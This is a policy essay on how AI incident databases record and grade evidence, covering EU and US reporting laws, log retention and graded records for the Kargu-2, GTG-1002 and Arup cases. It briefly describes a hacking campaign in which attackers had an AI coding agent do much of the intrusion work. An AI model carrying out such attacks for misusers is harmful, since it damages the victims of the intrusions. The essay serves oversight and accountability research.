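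A count of incident records can show that people have repeatedly alleged a certain kind of misuse, and the records can help investigators find similar cases. The count cannot show how common the misuse is, or that a company with 50 records is more dangerous than one with five, since the first may have more users. Yearly totals can also mislead, because the AI Incident Database may hold one record for a whole propaganda campaign and another for a single attack within it. Editors may also date an event by a lawsuit or a news article if nobody knows when it took place.

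### Mandatory reporting

Legal duties to report could reveal incidents that journalists never hear about. So far they cover a small part of AI use.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers, and in some cases deployers, of "high-risk" systems | Serious incidents linked to the system | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 in most other cases |
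| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of frontier developers | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | A handful of frontier developers | Much the same as in California | 72 hours |

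Under *Article 73*, a company does not need proof before it reports. If someone dies, it must report as soon as it suspects that the AI system caused the incident, and can send an incomplete report first. This standard is close to reasonable suspicion. The low threshold makes sense because the report is meant to start an inquiry, but a journalist who obtains one should not treat it as a finding. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* describes a standard form for these reports and an aim to align the EU's approach with the OECD's framework.

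The start date of Article 73 is confusing. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, amended the AI Act partly because technical standards and national oversight arrangements were late. According to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the delay for high-risk systems covers only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so, read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026.

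Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, reads the law differently. Its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* states that the duty to report serious incidents will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) also gives December 2027 as the start date for obligations on stand-alone high-risk systems. The bank is probably right about the practical effect, because the delayed sections include the rules that define a high-risk system, and a duty on providers of such systems is hard to enforce before those rules apply. Article 55 is in a different chapter and has applied since August 2025.

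SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the RAISE Act follows in January 2027. Many of the best-known misuse cases would probably fall outside all of these laws. The EU's Act excludes military systems and does not normally treat a voice-cloning program as high-risk, and a fraud like the one against Arup is far from catastrophic in scale.

The public will also see little of what companies report. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's reports go to different authorities, which have no duty to combine or publish them, and that neither American law requires public disclosure. California is due to publish anonymised summaries from 2027, but these can't be used to confirm or correct individual records. The AI Incident Database's preferred source is an official document, so mandatory reporting will improve its records only if regulators publish more than the law requires.

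### The case for inclusive recording

The best argument for a low standard of evidence is that databases miss far more incidents than they wrongly include. Atherton told TIME, "Without tracking failures, we can't fix them". Weak early reports are also worth saving because they may disappear from the web, and a later investigator may find that they fit a pattern.

Suppose a database contains 100 true records and 20 false ones. A stricter rule for including records might remove 15 of the false records but also 30 of the true ones. Someone citing a single record would benefit, because the chance that it was false would fall from 1 in 6 to 1 in 15. But someone looking for cases to investigate would lose nearly a third of the true records. How strict the rule should be therefore depends on how people use the database, and they use the same records for both purposes.

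The strongest objection is that the two kinds of error do not cancel out. A low standard of evidence admits more of what the media already cover, such as killer drones and celebrity deepfakes, where AI's role is often exaggerated, but it does not help record harms that leave no public trace. Under-reporting is therefore a good reason to look for harms that seldom reach the press and to accept thin evidence of them, but a much weaker reason to accept more thinly sourced stories about subjects that already get plenty of attention.

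Including unproven allegations can also harm the people and companies named in them. Careful readers will understand "allegedly", but the word may be missing from a search result or a chart, and allegations and convictions count equally in a total. Atherton and McGregor partly address this by telling researchers to read the attached reports and not to treat a title as a finding of liability. Many people who cite a database will never read its editorial guide, so the warning has to be visible in the record itself.

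## Applying investigators' standards to AI incident records

Editors of AI incident databases summarise what others have published, while sanctions panels and open-source investigators collect evidence themselves. Editors could still adopt many of the investigators' rules, because most of those rules cover how to describe and keep evidence once somebody has it.

| Rule | Purpose | Cost to a database | Fit |
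|---|---|---|---|
| State the method | Lets readers judge how editors reached a conclusion | Low | Good |
| Name or describe sources | Shows what a source could know and why it might mislead | A few minutes per source | Good |
| Seek independent corroboration | Stops repetition from passing as confirmation | Tracing each article to its origin | Partial: editors can count origins but rarely find new witnesses |
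| Preserve material with hashes | Keeps sources available and reveals later changes | Low for web pages, higher for video | Good for published material, poor for private logs |
| Offer an opportunity to reply | Is fair to the accused and may bring new evidence | Finding the right person, waiting and reading the answer | Partial |
| Date corrections | Shows people who cited an old version what has changed | Low per change, but someone must watch for new evidence | Good |
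| Keep confidential annexes | Lets investigators rely on evidence they can't safely publish | Secure storage, trusted staff and legal advice | Poor |

### Rules that editors could adopt

The AI Incident Database publishes its general method in the guide by Atherton and McGregor. When someone disputes the AI's role in an incident, editors can choose whether to add a note to the record explaining why they accepted that AI was involved. The database could require a short note in these cases.

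In an incident record, a sentence on how a source knows what it claims would be more useful than a letter grade. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), a comparison of security incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, grades each claim A, B or C. Level A covers primary evidence from a party to the incident, a technical report, a regulator or a standards body. Level B is reputable reporting that attributes the claim, and level C is inference or unverified text. Anthropic's attribution of the GTG-1002 hacking campaign to China would get an A, although the company gave no reasons for it.

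The same paper warns of "source laundering", in which an AI-generated answer puts a publisher's name beside a paragraph without showing which sentence the source supports. People do this too, as the Libya panel did with its shared footnote on the Kargu-2. The remedy is to link each claim to its own source.

Editors can also count original sources instead of articles. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, gathered 602 candidate records of failures and attacks involving AI agents, then merged 115 duplicates to leave 487. Every record includes a word-for-word quotation from its source, so readers can compare the quotation with the claim even if the web page later changes. A hash of the saved page would show whether the database's copy had changed.

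A database can be more flexible than a sanctions panel in offering an opportunity to reply, because editors can update its records after publication. An editor could write to each newly named party, publish the record after two weeks and add any later reply with its date. The database would need exceptions like the Libya panel's, because warning a man that his former partner has reported him for making sexual deepfakes of her could put her in danger.

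To handle corrections, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form that reporters mark as an initial, follow-up or final report under one incident number, with automatic timestamps. It also recommends that reporters state whether information is known, estimated or unknown. The paper's template offers that choice for dates, the number of people affected and economic damage, but not for the model's name and version, which are mandatory even though they are often the hardest facts to establish in misuse cases.

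Airwars already does much of this for civilian harm in Libya. Some sources reported that an air strike by Haftar's forces or the United Arab Emirates had injured a Hungarian photojournalist in Tripoli, while sources on Haftar's side claimed that the Tripoli government had abducted him. Airwars gives both accounts in its record, rates the location as accurate only to the neighbourhood and dates the last update to December 2024. In a separate record of shelling in the same city, it gives a range of one to three civilian deaths.

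Confidential annexes would be a poor fit for incident databases. A small charity that held secret evidence would be a target for hackers, a court might order it to hand the evidence over, and readers would have little reason to trust its summary. The charity would do better to direct the source to an organisation equipped to review the evidence, then record who reviewed it and what they concluded.

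### Missing investigators and expiring logs

Sanctions panels have a mandate from the Security Council, so the Libya panel could report a state's failure to cooperate as a breach. An editor of an AI incident database can record only that a company didn't answer an email. These databases also have no staff to inspect a drone or search an office.

Wei and Heim (2025) write in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that AI incident databases lack support from industry and government, and that most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors come from civil society. They examined nine safety-critical American industries and found that eight had reporting systems beyond independent databases.

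CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published *Explainer for "An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting"*, which recommends an independent agency to investigate significant AI incidents and make safety recommendations. The explainer cites transport investigation boards, which look for the root causes of accidents.

This model suits malfunctions better than misuse. Wei and Heim point out that reporting systems rarely both help an industry learn and hold people responsible, because people who expect a fine are less willing to report. The American aviation regulator runs at least eight voluntary reporting programmes for groups such as pilots, air traffic controllers and technicians. But a fraudster will not volunteer a report, and an inquiry into misuse has to establish who did it and what they intended. It would make sense to leave those questions to police and courts, and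 have the agency establish which system the culprit used, what it did and whether its safeguards failed. Police rarely publish good evidence on these points.

Even an official agency would achieve little if the logs had gone. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, set out what an investigator needs:

- the prompts and any outside information the model received
- its written reasoning, answers and actions
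- the tools it used, and any errors they returned
- timestamps, the exact model version and the settings

They suggest putting redacted extracts in incident reports and keeping fuller logs for investigators who ask. At the time, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage. A victim who realised after two months that someone had used AI might therefore find no log, unless the company had already flagged the account.

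Companies can't count on noticing every problem themselves. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Most of those incidents appear not to have involved misuse, so the share for misuse could be quite different. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that a legal minimum of six months may be too short when an attacker compromises an agent gradually.

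Keeping all logs for years would put privacy at risk, because logs contain private conversations, and Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes identify people even in anonymised data. Ezell and colleagues propose that companies keep logs for a default period and extend it when an incident needs investigation. A regulator could trigger the extension by ordering the company to preserve one account's logs, without seeing them at that stage, while a database editor could only ask the company to do so. Sidhu and colleagues also propose that companies store logs in a form that reveals tampering, which matters when the company holding the evidence may be at fault.

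Retiring a model can also prevent investigators from rerunning an incident, because they need the same model version in the same software environment. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, could not have run its experiments on Mythos 5 if the developer had withdrawn the model. Investigators need a version number rather than just a brand name because, as Atherton and McGregor warn, a product may change substantially between 2022 and 2026 under the same name. A duty to preserve evidence should therefore cover the model as well as the log.

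### A record graded by element

Some recent schemes rate their evidence. Kumar and colleagues rate 457 of their 487 records "high" confidence and 30 "medium", mainly according to whether they had an original source or a secondary report. They exclude another 52 leads from the registry because nobody could retrieve a supporting page. The grades show how well a record is sourced, but they do little to separate strong claims from weak ones because 94 per cent of records get the same grade. Kumar and colleagues also flag 113 records in which the AI's role is debatable, and this flag is more informative.

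A more useful record would grade each element of the claim separately. The format below is only an illustration, and no database or official body has adopted it. As in American intelligence assessments, confidence describes the evidence, not the likelihood:

- **High:** independent sources agree, or outsiders can inspect the evidence.
- **Moderate:** one source was in a position to know, but has no independent public support.
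- **Low:** the claim is an inference, or its basis is undisclosed.
- **No finding:** there is no usable evidence either way.

The last grade follows Mengesha and colleagues, who treat "principled abstention" as a valid result when the data can't support even a rough estimate. Every row in the three examples has a review date of 5 December 2026.

**Kargu-2 drones in Libya, 2020**

| Element | Best source | Independence | Confidence | Reply received |
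|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event: government forces attacked with Kargu-2s | UN panel's general account | Several kinds of source, not matched to claims | Moderate | None on file from Tripoli |
| Harm: the drones hurt someone | None | – | No finding | – |
| AI's involvement: software chose the targets | Panel's sentence on programming | Unknown | Low | STM, the manufacturer, denies it |
| System: Kargu-2 | Panel's table of arms transfers | Unknown | Moderate | STM's reported denial concerns autonomy |
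| Actor: Tripoli government's forces | Panel's general account | As for the event | Moderate | None on file from Tripoli |
| Intent: someone set the drones to attack without an operator | Panel's sentence on programming | Unknown | Low | STM says an operator presses a button |
| Causal contribution: autonomy changed the outcome | None | – | No finding | – |

The Libyan government's forces probably used Kargu-2s, but this record gives no basis for counting a death. A drone's internal log, or an account from the crew that set its mode, could raise the grade for AI involvement.

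**GTG-1002 hacking campaign, 2025**

| Element | Best source | Independence | Confidence | Reply received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event: hackers broke into several organisations | Anthropic's report | None published | Moderate | Victims unnamed |
| Harm: they stole data | Anthropic's account of two intrusions | None published | Moderate | Victims unnamed |
| AI's involvement: a model carried out much of the attack | Anthropic's unpublished logs | None published | Moderate | – |
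| System: Claude Code | Anthropic's unpublished logs | None published | Moderate | – |
| Actor: a Chinese state-sponsored group | Anthropic's statement, without reasons | None published | Low | None on file from China |
| Intent: espionage | Anthropic's account of the targets and cover story | None published | Moderate | None on file |
| Causal contribution: AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work | Anthropic's estimate, without a method | None published | Low | – |

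Every row depends on information from one company. An outside reviewer who read the logs could raise the grades for AI involvement and the system, but might still be unable to identify the group.

**Arup video call, 2024**

| Element | Best source | Independence | Confidence | Reply received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event: impostors on a call obtained 15 transfers | Hong Kong police | Arup confirmed the fraud | High | No suspect named |
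| Harm: Arup lost HK$200 million | Police account of the transfers | Arup could check its own accounts | High | – |
| AI's involvement: deepfakes played on the call | A police officer's statement | Arup may have repeated the police | Low | – |
| System: unidentified | None | – | No finding | – |
| Actor: unidentified | None | – | No finding | No suspect named |
| Intent: theft | The impersonation and the transfers | Police and Arup | High | – |
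| Causal contribution: the deepfakes persuaded the employee | The order of events | – | Low | – |

AI involvement in the Arup case gets a low grade because of the lack of published evidence, not because deepfakes are unlikely. When records don't make this distinction, a claim can become more specific as people repeat it. For example, Wei and Heim list a $25.6 million scam, evidently this one, among cases in which general-purpose AI systems helped. But nobody has publicly identified the software, and it could have been a specialised face-swapping or voice-cloning program.

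*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) proposes a way for insurers to reconstruct losses involving AI. Its template has another field that would be useful in incident records, listing both the evidence available and the evidence still needed. For Arup, the list of evidence still needed would begin with the recording of the call. A detective or journalist who later obtained the recording would then know which grade it could change.

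### The database's Kargu-2 entry

The AI Incident Database's *STM* page lists the Libyan case as Incident 121, "Autonomous Kargu-2 Drone Allegedly Remotely Used to Hunt down Libyan Soldiers". The title qualifies the hunting with "allegedly" but calls the drone "autonomous" without qualification. The description is more careful. It states that forces allegedly used a drone "powered by a computer vision model" to track down and attack fleeing enemies, but not that the drone chose its own targets.

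Several fields in the AI Incident Database entry are more definite than the evidence. The entry gives the date as 27 March 2020, when the Tripoli government announced an offensive, but the panel did not date any Kargu-2 attack. The entry also lists Libyan soldiers as the harmed party, although the panel identified no victim. The New York Times and NPR articles attached to the record both mention this gap.

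An older copy of the AI Incident Database's record has four attached reports, all press articles about the panel's findings, so they amount to one source for what happened in Libya. The UN report itself is not attached, though primary documents are preferred under the database's current guide. iAfrikan's *AI-powered drone deployed in Libya has possibly killed people* (2021), one of the four, opens with the claim that "it has been revealed" that the drone could identify and attack human targets there, which is more than the panel established. The STM page now shows a count of three reports, without explanation.

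The manufacturer's denial is also missing. The New York Times wrote that STM did not respond to its message, so someone who relied on the attached articles would think the company had stayed silent. Shephard Media later reported STM's denial. STM is an interested party and its denial includes no flight records, so it shouldn't change any grade, but readers should know about it.

A title such as "UN Panel Reported That Kargu-2 Drones in Libya Were Programmed to Attack Without a Data Link" would fix most of these problems. The editor could leave the harmed-party field blank, date the record to the panel's report and explain both choices in a note.

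The OECD's monitor has a different weakness. OECD's *AI-Powered KARGU Drones Deployed and Exported for Lethal Military Use* (2025) is a machine-written summary of the drone's abilities, new warheads and exports to more than ten countries. It mentions use in "military operations" but describes no particular attack, so an editor grading it by element would have no specific event to assess in the first row.

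### Objections to graded records

Grades can look more exact than they are. Two careful editors might disagree about whether the panel's account of the Kargu-2 attacks deserves "moderate" or "low", and American army captains contradicted themselves when they used the Admiralty code. Kumar and colleagues had a second person check every record, but they rightly decline to report how often the two people agreed, because the second could see the first's labels. A database could have two editors grade a sample of records separately and publish how often they agree. Each grade should also come with a sentence explaining it, so that readers can check the reasons even if they would have chosen a different grade.

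Adding the grades up would be misleading, because Arup has three "high" grades and GTG-1002 has none, yet the evidence that AI was involved is better for GTG-1002. Separate grades are more useful than a total for testing a conclusion. Among the records in which Kumar and colleagues judged that an AI agent had acted, 33 per cent involved real harm. Leaving out the records in which the AI's role is debatable lowers the figure only to 32 per cent, but it could be anywhere from 27 to 42 per cent, depending on how all the doubts are resolved.

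A demanding standard could also exclude victims whose cases are never investigated. A farmer who loses his savings to a cloned voice may have a bank statement but no newspaper article, forensic test or police report. Incident records can include such cases by requiring little evidence to open an entry and much more to attribute the incident to someone. His own account and a redacted bank record would be enough to open an entry, with the evidence graded "high" for the loss and "low" for the use of AI. Naming an accused person, company or state in the title would require a grade of at least "moderate" for the actor.

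Under that rule, China would not appear in the title of the GTG-1002 record. The description would still report Anthropic's unexplained attribution, because it is central to the case. Researchers could then choose their own threshold. For example, they could exclude the Arup case from a count of confirmed AI fraud but still find it when looking for similar scams.

Allowing people and companies named in a record to reply may favour the rich. A large company can send a polished answer within hours, while a freelance programmer accused of building a scam tool may miss the email or be unable to afford a lawyer. Editors can reduce this advantage by giving everyone the same space, accepting late replies and changing a grade only when a reply contains evidence. They should record silence as "no reply by [date]" and draw no conclusion from it. A wealthy party could still threaten to sue, and the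 editors of a small database might remove a sound record because they couldn't afford to defend it. Grading can't prevent that, though a record that attributes each claim to its source is easier to defend.

The work would also take time. The AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues counted them, so grading seven elements for each would require 10,220 decisions. At five minutes per decision, one person would need about 850 hours, or five months of full-time work, not including the time to send letters and check replies. Editors could start with records that name an accused party or involve a dispute about the AI's role, and mark the rest as ungraded.
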